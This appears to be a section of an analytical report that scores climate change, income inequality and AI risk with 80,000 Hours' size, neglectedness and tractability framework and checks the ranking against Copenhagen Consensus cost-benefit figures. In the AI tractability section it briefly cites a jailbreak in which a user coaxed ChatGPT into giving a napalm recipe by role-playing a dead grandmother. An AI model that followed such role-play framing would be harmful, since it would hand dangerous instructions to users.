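The factors can differ so much between problems that 80,000 Hours scores them on a logarithmic scale, where two extra points mean a tenfold increase. Adding the scores is equivalent to multiplying the original numbers, because log(*AB*) = log *A* + log *B*. The table combines rows from 80,000 Hours' three scales.

| Points | Size: healthy life years saved each year by solving the problem | Neglectedness: direct spending each year | Tractability: share solved by doubling direct effort |
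|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | $100 billion | 0.01% |
| 2 | 1,000 | $10 billion | 0.1% |
| 4 | 10,000 | $1 billion | 1% |
| 6 | 100,000 | $100 million | 10% |
| 8 | 1 million | $10 million | 100% |
| 10 | 10 million | $1 million | |
| 12 | 100 million | $100,000 or less | |
| 14 | 1 billion | | |

Neglectedness can also depend on the number of full-time staff, with ten people scoring the same as $1 million. If money and staff give different scores, the lower one counts, because it shows where most of the resources are. A problem with $10 billion a year and 1,000 staff would score 2 for money and 6 for staff, so its score is 2. (80,000 Hours gives 4 in its own version of this example, which doesn't match its table.)

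The two invented diseases score as follows:

common disease: 10 + 2 + 6 = 18

rare disease: 8 + 8 + 6 = 22

The rare disease scores four points higher, the same hundredfold difference as before. We can also convert the scores back into absolute amounts. 80,000 Hours estimates that for a problem with 20 points, one more worker saves about 100 healthy life years each year. At $100,000 per worker, the rate its neglectedness scale implies, that is $1,000 per healthy life year. A score of 22 then means $100 per healthy life year and a score of 18 means $10,000, as in the earlier table. 80,000 Hours warns that these conversions are extremely approximate and prefers to compare scores with each other.

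It is reasonably confident that one problem is better to work on than another if the lead is four points or more, and regards a lead of three or less as a close call. A rough calculation supports a threshold of about this size. Suppose each score is typically wrong by one point, or a factor of about three, and the errors are independent. Comparing two problems involves six scores, so the difference between the totals is typically wrong by √6, or about 2.4 points. A lead of four points would then favor the wrong problem about one time in twenty, and a lead of two points about one time in five.

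Tractability is usually the hardest factor to score, because it requires a prediction. If doubling the money removed only 1% of the rare disease instead of 10%, its total would fall to 20 and its lead would shrink to two points, making the two problems close. Some of 80,000 Hours' scores imply that one problem is 10,000 times as good to work on as another, but the organization doesn't believe the real differences are that large. A very high score may mean that somebody has made a mistake.

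People choosing a career can add as many as four points for how well a problem suits them. This bonus can make one problem a hundred times as good as another for a particular person, but it does not belong in a general ranking.

### Narrow problems and mismatched definitions

80,000 Hours points out that carefully chosen narrow problems tend to score better than broad ones. Malaria looks more pressing than global health as a whole, and health in Kenya more pressing than health in Costa Rica. Anyone who wants a cause to rank highly can define it to include only its most promising part.

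Defining a problem more narrowly doesn't by itself raise its score, however. If someone divides a problem into ten equal parts that each receive a tenth of the money, every part loses two points for size and gains two for neglectedness. A part scores better than the whole only if it is easier to solve or receives less than its share of the money. Scoring the parts separately may therefore help a donor find the best work within a broad problem. But it would be unfair to compare the most neglected part of one problem with the whole of another, such as one underfunded branch of AI safety with all of climate change.

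The formula also gives misleading results if size and neglectedness refer to different problems. Someone who counts the harm from every kind of cancer but only the money spent on one rare cancer will get a very high but meaningless score. A similar mistake is easy to make when much of the useful work is *indirect*, or done for other reasons. For example, many biologists make discoveries that help prevent ageing, though few scientists set out to do so.

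80,000 Hours normally counts only direct spending and lowers the tractability score to account for indirect spending. Suppose a problem receives $10 million of direct spending and $990 million of equally useful indirect spending, and that doubling the total would solve 10% of the problem. Doubling only the direct spending would raise the total by 1%, so it would solve roughly 0.1% of the problem.

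| What counts as spending | Neglectedness | Tractability | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct work only, $10 million | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| All useful work, $1 billion | 4 | 6 | 10 |
| Direct work for neglectedness, all work for tractability | 8 | 6 | 14 |

Either definition works if the scorer uses it for both factors, but mixing them makes the problem's score a hundred times too high.

### Problems that yield nothing until solved

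In *Against neglectedness*, the forum writer Arepo (2017) objected that progress on some problems does almost no good until the work is finished. Arepo's examples include developing a vaccine, wiping out an infectious disease and building fusion power. Safe AI is another, if even a small flaw in an AI system could lead to disaster. In such cases the first 99% of the work seems worthless and the last 1% enormously valuable, so Arepo would use the average value of each percentage point. Arepo also doubts that diminishing returns matter when somebody has to do all the work anyway.

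The chance of success is a good way to measure progress in research. 80,000 Hours treats a 10% chance of solving a whole problem as equal to solving 10% of it for certain. If nobody knows how much work remains, each extra dollar adds some chance of success, and Cotton-Barratt's argument about unknown difficulty suggests that this chance grows roughly logarithmically with spending.

The answer works less well when everyone knows what a solution costs. If a bridge costs $100 million and donors have promised $60 million, another $1 million builds nothing unless someone provides the remaining $39 million. A donor should then estimate the probability that their money will determine whether the bridge gets built, and the amount already promised is a poor guide to that probability.

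The formula also fails when nobody has spent anything on a problem, because calculating the percentage increase in spending then means dividing by zero. 80,000 Hours avoids this by assuming that every problem receives at least $1 million a year unless a thorough search shows otherwise. One of Arepo's readers added that the formula is meant for additions that are small compared with existing resources, as most donors' and workers' contributions are.

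### Whether neglectedness is needed at all

Arepo considers the middle terms empty because they cancel, as would any other quantity that the formula both multiplied and divided by. A related complaint is that someone who already knows what share of a problem $1 million would solve can multiply that share by the problem's size and ignore current spending.

Both points are correct as algebra. The split is useful only because people often find the parts easier to estimate than the whole. Most people couldn't say how much $1 million would reduce the risk from AI, but they can find out roughly how much money AI safety receives and at least discuss what twice as many researchers would achieve. 80,000 Hours agrees that it makes sense to compare past cost-effectiveness directly where better data exist, as they do for some health programmes. It recommends the three factors for political campaigns,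 original research and poorly studied fields.

Someone who calls a problem tractable because hardly anyone has tried to solve it, and then adds points for neglectedness, counts the same advantage twice. Asking what doubling the effort would achieve helps prevent this, because it removes the effect of the field's current funding.

Arepo worries that, in practice, people dismiss problems merely for being crowded. At the time, 80,000 Hours listed the US government's spending of $8 billion a year on climate change as an argument against working on it. Arepo found this odd, since no entrepreneur would avoid an industry just because a lot of money had flowed into it. Crowding could even be a good sign if people choose their causes sensibly. One reader doubted this, because people seem to choose much less carefully between causes than within them. 80,000 Hours treats neglect as a good sign only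 if other people have bad reasons for ignoring the problem.

One such reason is that most people don't value those who would benefit. 80,000 Hours thinks society greatly undervalues future generations, so it expects to find cheap ways of helping them. That gives someone who shares society's view of future people no reason to work on a neglected problem.

In the discussion of Arepo's essay, a member of 80,000 Hours accepted that such objections probably narrow the gap between AI safety and climate change, but didn't think they reversed the ranking.

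### Exchange rates that hide value judgements

Healthy life years are only one of four measures on the 80,000 Hours size scale. It gives 14 points to each of these achievements:

- reducing the risk of human extinction by one percentage point
- raising the world's economic output by $100 trillion a year
- raising the incomes of the poorest two billion people by $3 trillion
- saving one billion healthy life years each year

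Treating these as equal implies how much each is worth relative to the others. A healthy life year counts as much as $100,000 of general output or $3,000 of income for the poorest, so a dollar for the poorest counts as much as $33 of general output. The value given to reducing extinction risk involves a judgement about future people. People alive today have about 328 billion years left to live, so a one-percentage-point reduction in the risk saves them 3.3 billion years. 80,000 Hours equates that reduction with a billion healthy life years each year until 2100, or about 75 billion in total. That is 23 times as much, so it is counting far more than the lives of people now living.

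Someone who counts only those people should take almost three points off any problem that matters mainly because of extinction. Someone who expects humanity to last another 10,000 years at today's population, and counts everyone who lives in that time equally, should add about two points. Their scores for the same problem would differ by nearly five points, more than the four-point lead that 80,000 Hours treats as meaningful.

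80,000 Hours calls its exchange rates extremely uncertain and says they don't fully reflect its latest thinking. It trusts the scores most when two problems share a measure, as malaria and cancer do. AI, climate change and inequality don't share one. The case for working on AI is mostly about extinction, the case for working on inequality is mostly about income, and the case for working on climate change is about both health and income. Anyone who scores the three should therefore show the result under more than one set of exchange rates.

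### Significance, persistence and contingency

MacAskill and colleagues designed a different formula for judging how much a single event or decision changes the future. It looks at some feature of the world, such as a law or an institution, and multiplies three quantities:

- *Significance* is the average value the feature adds per year during the extra time for which the event is responsible.
- *Persistence* is how long the feature lasts in total, given the event.
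- *Contingency* is the share of that time that would not have happened without the event.

If *V* is the value of the feature, *T* is how long it lasts, and Δ marks the change caused by the event, then:

(Δ*V* ÷ Δ*T*) × *T* × (Δ*T* ÷ *T*) = Δ*V*

Their numerical example works well for a law. Suppose the law would do 1, 2, 4 and 8 units of good in four successive decades. Without a campaign, it would be in force only in the second and third decades, but with the campaign it is in force in all four. Its persistence is four decades and its contingency is one half. The campaign adds the first and fourth decades, which are worth 1 + 8 = 9 units, so the significance is 4.5 units per decade:

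4.5 × 4 × ½ = 9

We could have found the 9 by addition. The separate factors are more useful when the amounts are uncertain, because they make us consider how long a change will last and whether it would have happened anyway. A tax reform has low persistence if the next government repeals it, and a solar technology has low contingency if another laboratory would have invented it a year later. Cotton-Barratt made a similar allowance in his work on research by assuming that people will eventually solve most soluble problems, so extra money mainly brings the solution forward.

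This formula can supply the size factor in the older one. Someone could use it to estimate the long-run value of progress on a problem, then use tractability and neglectedness to estimate how much progress a dollar buys. It adds little for a steady harm such as malaria, where most of the benefit comes soon and is easy to count. It is better suited to changes that might last for centuries, such as a new constitution, a permanent dictatorship or the survival of humanity. Thorstad's argument about continuing risk is largely about persistence, because it depends on how long humanity would last after escaping one disaster.

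## Scoring how neglected and how tractable each problem is

We can add up the effort each problem already gets, although the total depends heavily on what we include. We have to rely largely on judgement to estimate what doubling that effort would achieve, especially for AI.

### Spending on climate change

In *Global Landscape of Climate Finance 2026*, Abraham, de Aragão Fernandes and colleagues (2026) at the research organisation Climate Policy Initiative estimate that the world invested just over $2 trillion in cutting emissions and adapting to warming in 2024, and about $2.06 trillion in 2025. Growth slowed from 30% in 2021 to about 2.5% in 2025, and they think the world needs at least $6.2 trillion a year by 2035.

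Much of this money is spent for reasons other than fighting climate change. In 2024, commercial lenders supplied $572 billion, companies $327 billion, and households $333 billion, which went on things like electric cars, heat pumps and efficient appliances. A family that buys an electric car because it is cheaper to run helps the climate without intending to. Governments supplied $140 billion directly, and public banks and state-owned companies supplied about $600 billion more, much of it as loans.

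Donors give far less. ClimateWorks' *Funding trends 2026* (2026) estimates that foundations and individuals gave between $11.7 billion and $18.4 billion to cut emissions in 2024, about 2.1% of charitable giving worldwide. If we count only donations and direct government spending as deliberate, the total is about $155 billion, less than a tenth of the full amount.

### Spending on inequality

Governments spend far more on redistributing income than anyone spends on the climate. 80,000 Hours' *How we rank the world’s most pressing problems (and why)* puts US welfare spending at $1.7 trillion a year. The US produces about a quarter of the world's output, so if every country spent the same share of its income, the total would be close to $7 trillion. Poor countries spend a smaller share than the US, and much of Europe spends a larger one.

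Nearly all of this spending is deliberate, unlike most climate finance, because governments pay benefits to help people with low incomes. Counting only deliberate effort therefore hardly changes the total.

Foreign aid, which targets the gap between countries, is much smaller and is shrinking. 80,000 Hours puts it at under $200 billion a year. The environmental group NRDC reports in *Midway Through a Tumultuous 2026, Where Do We Stand* (2026) that aid fell by 23.3% in 2025, the largest drop on record, and that forecasters expect another 6.9% fall in 2026. If aid was $200 billion in 2024, these two falls would bring it to about $143 billion.

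Research on redistribution and campaigns for it cost a tiny fraction of the transfers. The scores below assume $1 billion a year for research and campaigns combined, which is a guess.

### Spending on AI safety

Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) lists the main donors to AI safety. Its figures for 2025 add up to about $570 million, and its estimates for 2026 add up to $1.85 billion, more than three times as much. The 2026 total includes $1 billion from Coefficient Giving and $250 million from the foundation that owns a large stake in OpenAI.

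The 2026 total is probably too high. Coefficient's $1 billion covers all catastrophic risks, including pandemics, and some money appears twice because donors fund each other's programmes. In June the OpenAI Foundation said it was finalising more than $130 million in grants for "AI resilience", which includes defences against biological attacks, but by November it had not published a list of the grants.

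The individual estimates are rough too. An earlier edition of the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* projected that one donor, Longview Philanthropy, would give $350 million in 2026, based on doubling what Longview had reported moving in the first half of the year. The latest edition lowers the estimate to $200 million.

Estimates of how many people work on a problem depend on who is counted. 80,000 Hours cites a 2025 analysis that found 1,100 people working on existential risks from AI, up from about 400 in 2022. The analysis covered only organisations that describe their work as AI safety, and 80,000 Hours thinks the true number is a few thousand. The Nature Conservancy, a single environmental charity, has 3,000 to 4,000 employees.

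AI companies also employ safety researchers, but they don't report safety budgets that can be added up. If they spend as much as donors do, the total is $3.7 billion. Governments also fund a few national institutes, whose budgets are small in comparison.

Funding could grow quickly. OpenAI says its foundation expects to invest at least $1 billion over a year across four areas, only one of which is AI resilience. It says the foundation has also committed $25 billion over the longer term to AI resilience and curing diseases. The news site TNW reports an estimate that the OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic's founders and staff hold about $370 billion for charity. Paying out a tenth of that each year would add $37 billion in new giving across all causes.

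### Neglectedness scores

The 80,000 Hours scale stops at zero points, for spending of $100 billion a year. Two of our problems receive more than that, so the scale has to continue below zero:

neglectedness = 2 × (11 − log₁₀ of yearly spending in dollars)

For all climate finance, this gives 2 × (11 − 12.3) = −2.6. The table shows scores in brackets. For AI, the first column includes the roughly $200 billion the world spends on cybersecurity each year, because security software protects people from AI-assisted hackers whether or not its makers designed it for that.

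| | All useful spending | Deliberate spending | Donations and advocacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Climate change | $2.06 trillion (−2.6) | $155 billion (−0.4) | $15 billion (1.6) |
| Income inequality | $7 trillion (−3.7) | $7 trillion (−3.7) | $1 billion, assumed (4.0) |
| AI | $200 billion (−0.6) | $3.7 billion (2.9) | $1.85 billion (3.5) |

AI is the most neglected problem in the first two columns. In the last column, inequality is slightly more neglected, but only because of the assumption that advocates spend $1 billion. If they spend $10 billion, inequality's score drops to 2.0.

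On this scale, even large errors in the AI figures change the score only modestly. If companies spent ten times as much on safety as donors do, AI's score for deliberate spending would fall from 2.9 to 1.4. Even if the whole $37 billion a year went to AI safety, the score would fall by only about two points.

80,000 Hours also scores problems by how many people work on them, and a problem with a few thousand workers would score about five points. AI gets the lower score based on spending, because salaries and computing in AI safety cost several times the $100,000 per worker on which the scale is based.

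### Tractability of climate change

Climate change has the clearest record of progress. Abraham and colleagues report that between 2010 and 2024 the lifetime cost of a unit of electricity fell by around 90% for solar panels, 70% for onshore wind and 62% for offshore wind, and the cost of battery storage fell by 93%.

Past spending on a problem can raise the returns to further spending, which weakens the assumption that crowded problems offer poor returns. Early subsidies and investment, for example, helped make solar power cheap, so each later dollar could buy more. A neglectedness score doesn't capture this effect, so the tractability score has to include it.

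Projected warming has also fallen. UNEP attributed two-thirds of the 0.3°C improvement in its 2025 projection to policies and pledges. Lowering warming from 3.0°C to 2.8°C would prevent more than five million deaths by 2100, according to the power rule fitted to Bressler's totals. The longer decline from about 4°C is less reliable evidence, because some of the earlier projections assumed more coal use than was ever likely.

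Suppose that doubling all climate finance would lower warming in 2100 from 2.8°C to 2.4°C, a little over halfway to the 2.1°C that UNEP expects if countries meet their net-zero targets. Deaths from temperature would fall by almost half. But the income lost over the century would fall by only about a fifth, because the world has already warmed by 1.4°C and the damage from that warming continues either way. If we value a year of life at four years of income, lost income makes up most of the harm, so doubling climate finance would solve about a fifth of the problem. That scores 6.6 points for tractability.

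A donor may find better opportunities than average. Energy, transport and buildings receive nearly 95% of the money for cutting emissions, while industry gets $29 billion a year. Adaptation receives only $64 billion.

### Tractability of inequality

Taxes and transfers reliably lower the Gini index. In France they cut it from slightly above 0.5 to about 0.3, and in the United States from about 0.5 to slightly below 0.4. Part of the drop comes from pensions. Retired people have little other income, so they count as poor before taxes and transfers even if they were well paid all their working lives.

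Arithmetic gives a useful guide to what extra transfers would do. If a government taxes everyone at the same rate and shares the proceeds equally, the Gini falls by the same percentage as the tax. Suppose village A, where the incomes are 1, 2, 3, 4 and 10, introduces a 25% tax. It raises 5 and pays 1 to each villager:

new incomes: 1.75, 2.5, 3.25, 4 and 8.5

new Gini: 0.40 × (1 − 0.25) = 0.30

Doubling the world's $7 trillion of transfers would redistribute another 6% of world income. In a country with a Gini index of 0.40, that would lower the index by about 0.024, to 0.376, which is roughly half the 0.05 reduction we used to measure the problem's size. Transfers that go mainly to the poorest would lower it more.

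Higher taxes can also shrink the economy. By Sen's measure, a 4% fall in average income would cancel the whole gain. If lower income cancels half of the gain, doubling transfers solves a quarter of the problem, for a score of 6.8 points.

Governments know how to redistribute income, but many voters don't want to pay for more redistribution. Tractability in this sense measures what the money would achieve if someone provided it, not whether a campaigner could persuade a parliament to provide it.

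### Tractability of AI risk

Work on AI risk has no equivalent of the falling price of solar panels. Researchers have taught AI systems to refuse many dangerous requests, but people still find ways around the refusals. One user tried to get the recipe for napalm as a bedtime story by asking ChatGPT to play a dead grandmother who used to work in a napalm factory.

AI regulation has a short track record. In October 2023, President Biden ordered American AI companies to share safety test results with the government before releasing powerful systems. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, so any protection it gave lasted little more than a year.

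We can't measure the benefit of AI safety work directly, because success means a disaster doesn't happen, and it probably wouldn't have happened this year anyway. Comparing forecasts before and after a safety programme doesn't help much either, because well-informed people disagree about the probability of a catastrophe by a factor of 200, which would hide any improvement of a few per cent. Some safety research may also increase the danger. Training models on human feedback began partly as a way to make them follow people's wishes, but it also helped turn them into popular products, which drew more money into building more powerful models.

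Expert opinion gives a rough estimate. The panel surveyed by Saeri and colleagues thought that cost-effective efforts would lower the chance of a catastrophe from dangerous capabilities from 21.5% to 12%, a fall of 44%. If those efforts cost a hundred times present spending, they would take 6.6 doublings:

44% ÷ 6.6 ≈ 7% per doubling

That is probably too optimistic, and nobody has estimated the cost of the efforts the experts had in mind. A more cautious guess is that doubling the $3.7 billion would remove 1% of the risk, which gives a score of 4. The true figure could easily be ten times higher or lower, so this score may be wrong by two points in either direction.

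### The combined scores

The size scores use the earlier totals of healthy life years lost up to 2100, converted to yearly averages. For instance, inequality causes a loss of 12.8 billion healthy life years over 75 years, or 171 million a year, which scores 12.5. All the scores treat a year of life as worth four years of income. The rows that include future generations assume that humanity could last 10,000 years at today's population, and they use Ord's estimate of a 1 in 1,000 chance of an existential catastrophe from climate change.

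| | Size | Neglectedness | Tractability | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **People living this century** | | | | |
| Climate change | 12.0 | −2.6 | 6.6 | 16.0 |
| Income inequality | 12.5 | −3.7 | 6.8 | 15.6 |
| AI, experts' forecast (3%) | 12.5 | 2.9 | 4.0 | 19.4 |
| AI, superforecasters (0.38%) | 10.8 | 2.9 | 4.0 | 17.7 |
| **With future generations** | | | | |
| Climate change | 14.2 | −2.6 | 6.6 | 18.2 |
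| Income inequality | 12.5 | −3.7 | 6.8 | 15.6 |
| AI, experts' forecast (3%) | 17.0 | 2.9 | 4.0 | 23.9 |
| AI, superforecasters (0.38%) | 15.2 | 2.9 | 4.0 | 22.1 |

The table counts all useful spending for climate change and inequality, but only deliberate spending for AI. This difference doesn't inflate the scores, because each problem's tractability score is based on doubling the same spending that its neglectedness score counts.

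AI ranks first in every case, but its lead is small if we leave out future generations. It is then 3.4 points ahead of climate change using the experts' forecast and 1.7 points ahead using the superforecasters'. Both leads are below the four points that 80,000 Hours looks for. If we count future generations, the leads grow to 5.7 and 3.9 points.

Neglectedness adds the most to AI's lead over climate change, at 5.5 points. Size contributes between −1.2 and 2.8 points, and tractability subtracts 2.6. If the scale stopped at zero, inequality would gain 3.7 points and score almost as high as AI does in the experts' version for people living this century. Leaving out negative scores, perhaps because the published table has none, therefore hides most of AI's advantage over inequality.

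AI's tractability is the least certain entry, so we checked how low it could be before climate change came out ahead. If we count only people living this century, AI stays ahead as long as doubling the effort removes more than about 0.02% of the risk under the experts' forecast, or about 0.15% under the superforecasters' forecast. If the superforecasters' estimate is ten times too high, the threshold rises to 1.5%, and climate change narrowly wins at our guess of 1%. If we also count future generations, AI would still lead in that case by about two points.

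These scores compare the average dollar spent on each problem, but campaigners hope to move far more money than they spend. A lead of 3.4 points means that a dollar for AI does about 50 times as much good as a dollar of climate finance. A climate charity could therefore match the average AI dollar if each dollar it spent on campaigning brought about $50 of extra climate finance, or $7 using the superforecasters' forecast. An inequality campaign would have to win about $80 of new transfers per dollar, or $11 using that forecast. Some campaigns may well do this, so a donor's evidence about a particular charity should count for more than these totals. Good campaigns for AI regulation could also do more good per dollar than the average for AI.

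Inequality's score also depends on who receives the money. The poorest 800 million people live on about $1,000 a year each. If four years of income are worth one year of life, giving them $4,000 in small sums does as much good as saving one healthy life year. Cash for the poorest then scores about 18.8, which is higher than AI's score using the superforecasters' forecast but lower than its score using the experts'. For Americans on the official poverty line, who live on $15,650 a year, the same benefit costs over $60,000, so giving them cash scores about 16.4. The case for ranking inequality above AI is therefore stronger if inequality means inequality between countries.

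### The 80,000 Hours list

The best-known ranking by this method is 80,000 Hours' list of pressing problems. The list used to sort problems into separate categories but is now closer to a single ranking, according to the organization's *Updates to our list of the world’s most pressing problems* (2025). It currently puts AI systems that seek power first, people who use AI to seize power second, and engineered pandemics third. Climate change is last on the main list, just below health in poor countries, and income inequality isn't on it.

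AI's lead used to look even larger. Effective Altruism Concepts' *80,000 Hours focus area recommendations* notes that the 2016 scores made AI risk over a thousand times as promising as health in the developing world, the lowest-scoring of the ten areas.

80,000 Hours says its ranking depends a lot on its assumptions. It expects AI that can do most human work to arrive soon, possibly within a decade. It prioritizes existential risks, counts all future generations, and will support work that may achieve nothing if the possible benefit is large enough. Without these views, it says, AI would stand out less, and factory farming and global health would move up. If it also gave no weight to animals, global health might come first, but climate change doesn't come first in any of the cases it describes.

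80,000 Hours thinks that if transformative AI arrives by 2030, AI and pandemics would plausibly still come first for someone who cares only about people, and not about future generations. Our scores don't support this claim as easily. 80,000 Hours also cites charities that can save a child's life for $3,000. If the child gains 60 healthy years, each year costs $50, which scores about 22.6, well above AI's 19.4. To match that, AI would need to carry something like a 10% chance of extinction, and doubling the effort would have to remove a tenth of that risk. Some AI researchers believe both, but neither median forecast is close to 10%.

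Climate change's rank on the 80,000 Hours list deserves less weight than AI's. The organization decided in April 2025 to concentrate on AI and no longer investigates unrelated problems, so its view of climate change will become outdated. 80,000 Hours is also "pretty sure" that the order is wrong in at least some ways.

### Does attention to AI take resources from other problems?

Richards and colleagues feared that alarm about extinction would draw attention away from present harms, and Stokes complained that AI was crowding out climate change. If they are right, ranking AI first has a downside that the scores don't include.

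Hoes and Gilardi tested the first version of the claim in three online experiments with 10,800 participants. Some read headlines about AI as a catastrophic threat, while others read about its present harms or its benefits. The headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe, but no less worried about present harms such as bias. In all the groups, people were much more worried about present harms than about catastrophe.

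Events after the 2023 statement fit that result. Google searches for AI ethics and algorithmic bias rose after the surge in news about extinction risk. In November 2023 ten American foundations promised more than $200 million for work on AI's present harms. Biden's order on AI, issued a few days earlier, covered fraud, discrimination and job losses as well as dangerous capabilities.

But all of this concerns competition between two kinds of worry about AI. A headline about extinction may remind people of AI's other faults, but it gives them no reason to think about climate change. The experiments also measured opinions just after reading, while Stokes was complaining about news coverage. A front page has a fixed amount of space, so AI could displace climate stories even if readers care about the climate as much as before.

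Funding is easier to track. Foundations gave a record $6 billion to climate mitigation in 2024, more than double the 2020 amount. In the Packard Foundation's *In Conversation Nancy Lindborg and Helen Mountford*, Mountford said early evidence suggested that giving held steady or rose in 2025. AI safety funding grew fast over the same period, so it can't have caused an overall fall in climate giving, though climate giving might have grown faster without it.

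AI safety funding is also too small to have diverted much money from other causes. Donors expect to give $1.85 billion in 2026. If all of it had come from climate philanthropy, that philanthropy would have shrunk by 10% to 16%, and total climate finance by less than 0.1%. The cuts to foreign aid are many times larger than AI safety's funding, and the United States accounted for 70% of the fall in aid in 2025. Abraham and colleagues attribute the decline in international public climate finance to tight budgets, competing demands and higher interest rates.

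Work on AI does displace work on other problems inside organisations that compare causes. 80,000 Hours stopped researching climate change to work on AI, and Coefficient Giving can't spend the same dollar on AI and on its other causes. But money can also move from AI to other causes. Coefficient invests in some AI and biosecurity companies, and by default it donates the shares to the Against Malaria Foundation. The foundation says Coefficient expects these donations to total hundreds of millions of dollars by the end of 2027. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, whose grants go mostly to reducing existential risk from AI, set aside $2–4 million for climate change in 2026.

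## Checking the ranking with costs and benefits

The scores compare whole problems, using a guess about what twice as much money would achieve, while *cost-benefit analysis* compares particular policies. An economist estimates everything a policy would achieve, converts it into dollars and divides by the cost. If $10 million of mosquito nets prevent illness and deaths valued at $480 million, the nets have a *benefit-cost ratio* of 48. The total harm from malaria matters only because it limits how many nets are useful.

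A huge problem can therefore have no good policies, while a small one has several. Someone with a fixed budget should start with the policy that has the highest ratio of benefits to costs and work down the list until the money runs out.

### The Copenhagen Consensus

The best-known rankings of this kind come from the Copenhagen Consensus, which the Danish political scientist Bjørn Lomborg started in 2004. It became a think tank in 2006 and has relied mainly on private donations since 2012, according to *Situating Bjørn Lomborg in the History of Climate Politics* (Olsen and Andersen, 2025). Lomborg accepts that climate change is real but argues against drastic measures to cut emissions.

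In *Seeking a global solution*, the economist Jeffrey Sachs describes the first round of the Copenhagen Consensus. Eight economists had to decide how rich countries should spend an extra $50 billion over five years. They received one background paper and two short replies on each proposal, and had five days to discuss 32 proposals. They rated programmes against HIV/AIDS and malaria "very good" and three climate proposals "bad". For a later ranking of climate policies, each panellist made a separate list and the Copenhagen Consensus took the median.

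Climate measures have often come near the bottom. The New Republic's *Splitting The Baby In Copenhagen* describes a round in which adding iron and iodine to food came third of 30 and cutting emissions came last. Lomborg, in *Global Problems, Smart Solutions*, says that five economists judged 21 papers to rank climate policies alone. They put research on geoengineering (such as reflecting sunlight to cool the planet) first and carbon pricing last. Two experts who had worked on the proposals objected to this result in *Lomborg's economists missed opportunity*.

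In 2023, the Copenhagen Consensus Center chose 12 policies for the poorer half of the world, including tuberculosis treatment, childhood vaccines and freer trade, and it was still promoting them in a 2025 leaflet. Its *Best things first* says they would save 4.2 million lives a year for about $41 billion. Policies had to return at least $15 per dollar to qualify. Its *Interventions not meeting the $15 return on the dollar criteria* gives the benefit-cost ratios of some that fell short. The table adds three that qualified, taken from the forum post *Copenhagen Consensus Center's best investment papers*.

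| Policy | Benefit per dollar |
|---|---|
| Online systems for government purchasing | $125 |
| Tuberculosis diagnosis and care | $46 |
| Better nutrition for young children | $18 |
| Peacekeeping after a treaty | About $5 |
| Clean drinking water | $4 |
| Sanitation | $3 |
| An efficient global carbon tax | About $2 |

These ratios can change a lot. Marine reserves had a ratio of 24 in 2015, but it fell to a few dollars of benefit per dollar spent once researchers counted the losses of people who could no longer fish there. The ratio for heart medication rose from 7 to 16 as drugs and screening became cheaper.

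### Why climate policy does badly

A carbon tax imposes costs now, while most of its benefits come late this century or later. The 2023 project discounted future benefits at 8% a year, so a dollar of benefit in 2080 counts for less than two cents today.

Ecoshock (2009), a website critical of Lomborg, gives an example of how much the rate matters. An energy research programme had a ratio of 16 with a discount rate of 4%, and 28.5 with a rate of 3%. That difference is what we would expect if all the benefits came about 60 years after the costs. On the same assumption, the 8% rate would cut the ratio to:

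16 × (1.04 ÷ 1.08)^60 ≈ 1.7

The Center replies that people in poor countries don't put the distant future first, and that a lower discount rate would also raise the value of education and tuberculosis treatment. But a lower rate raises the value of later benefits more. Cutting it from 8% to 4% doubles the value of a benefit that arrives in 20 years and multiplies the value of one that arrives in 60 years by nearly ten. Governments of poor, fast-growing countries do use rates near 8%, but rich countries, which would pay for much of the work on emissions, typically use about 4%.

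Sachs objected mainly to the fixed budget. At $10 billion a year, it was 0.03% of the donor countries' income, and a budget that size favoured small, cheap schemes. Rich countries had already promised to raise aid by about 14 times that amount. With so little money to divide, the panel rated a carbon tax "bad" even though the background paper gave it a benefit-cost ratio of 2.

A benefit-cost ratio of 2 is bad only if the money would otherwise go to something better. Suppose a vaccine programme costs $1 billion and returns 50 to 1, while a carbon tax costs $500 billion and returns 2 to 1. The net gain is $49 billion from the vaccines and $500 billion from the tax. A donor with $1 billion should buy vaccines, but a government can do both, since a carbon tax doesn't use up its aid budget.

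The ranking also depended on the choice of options. Both commentators on the climate paper supported early limits on emissions that would tighten over time, and one proposed a carbon tax that started low and rose gradually. The panel showed interest in this tax but didn't rank it, because nobody had examined it in detail. Sachs thought that with more time, the panel might have made headlines for supporting a carbon tax. He also complained that the panel included no natural scientists or public health specialists.

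### Where AI would come on the list

The Copenhagen Consensus doesn't seem to have ranked any policy on AI. Ecoshock lists the ten issues for the 2012 round, from armed conflict to water and sanitation, and AI was not one of them. None of the 12 current policies is about AI either.

The Center's treatment of war suggests how AI would rank. It agrees that peace is extremely valuable, but it found little evidence that even very expensive policies can prevent wars. AI safety has the same problem, because nobody has measured how much any programme lowers the risk of catastrophe.

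We can still make a rough comparison using the guess behind AI's tractability score, which is that spending an extra $3.7 billion a year would remove 1% of the risk. Over 75 years, this would cost $278 billion. It would save an expected 3.2 million lives if the experts' forecast is right, or 450,000 if the superforecasters' forecast is.

| | Cost per life saved |
|---|---|
| The Center's 12 policies, on average | About $10,000 |
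| AI safety, experts' forecast | $87,000 |
| AI safety, superforecasters' forecast | $617,000 |

The 2023 project valued a life in the poorer half of the world at about $150,000 in 2025. If we apply that value to everyone, AI safety returns $1.70 per dollar under the experts' forecast and 24 cents under the superforecasters'. The first figure is close to the carbon tax's return. The 12 policies are even better value than the table shows, because some of the $41 billion pays for schooling and other benefits besides saving lives.

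### How much the risk from AI could justify spending

The Stanford economist Charles Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, asked what lowering the risk from AI is worth to people alive today, without comparing it to other causes. At the US value of about $10 million a life, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth:

1% × $10 million = $100,000 per person

That is more than a year of US output per head, about $85,000. Spread over 20 years, it comes to $5,000 a year, so Jones suggests that spending about 5% of GDP a year could be justified. He points out that the United States gave up nearly 4% of GDP during the COVID-19 pandemic in response to a mortality risk of about 0.3%, though he doesn't claim that was the right amount.

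The $100,000 is what people would pay to remove the whole risk, and real spending might remove very little of it. Jones's model therefore includes the effectiveness of spending, meaning the percentage fall in risk from a 1% increase in spending. If *s* is the share of GDP spent, then:

*s* ÷ (1 − *s*) = effectiveness × risk × value of life

A life valued at $10 million is worth about 180 years of average consumption. With a low effectiveness of 0.01 and a risk of 1%, the right-hand side is 0.01 × 1% × 180, or 1.8%.

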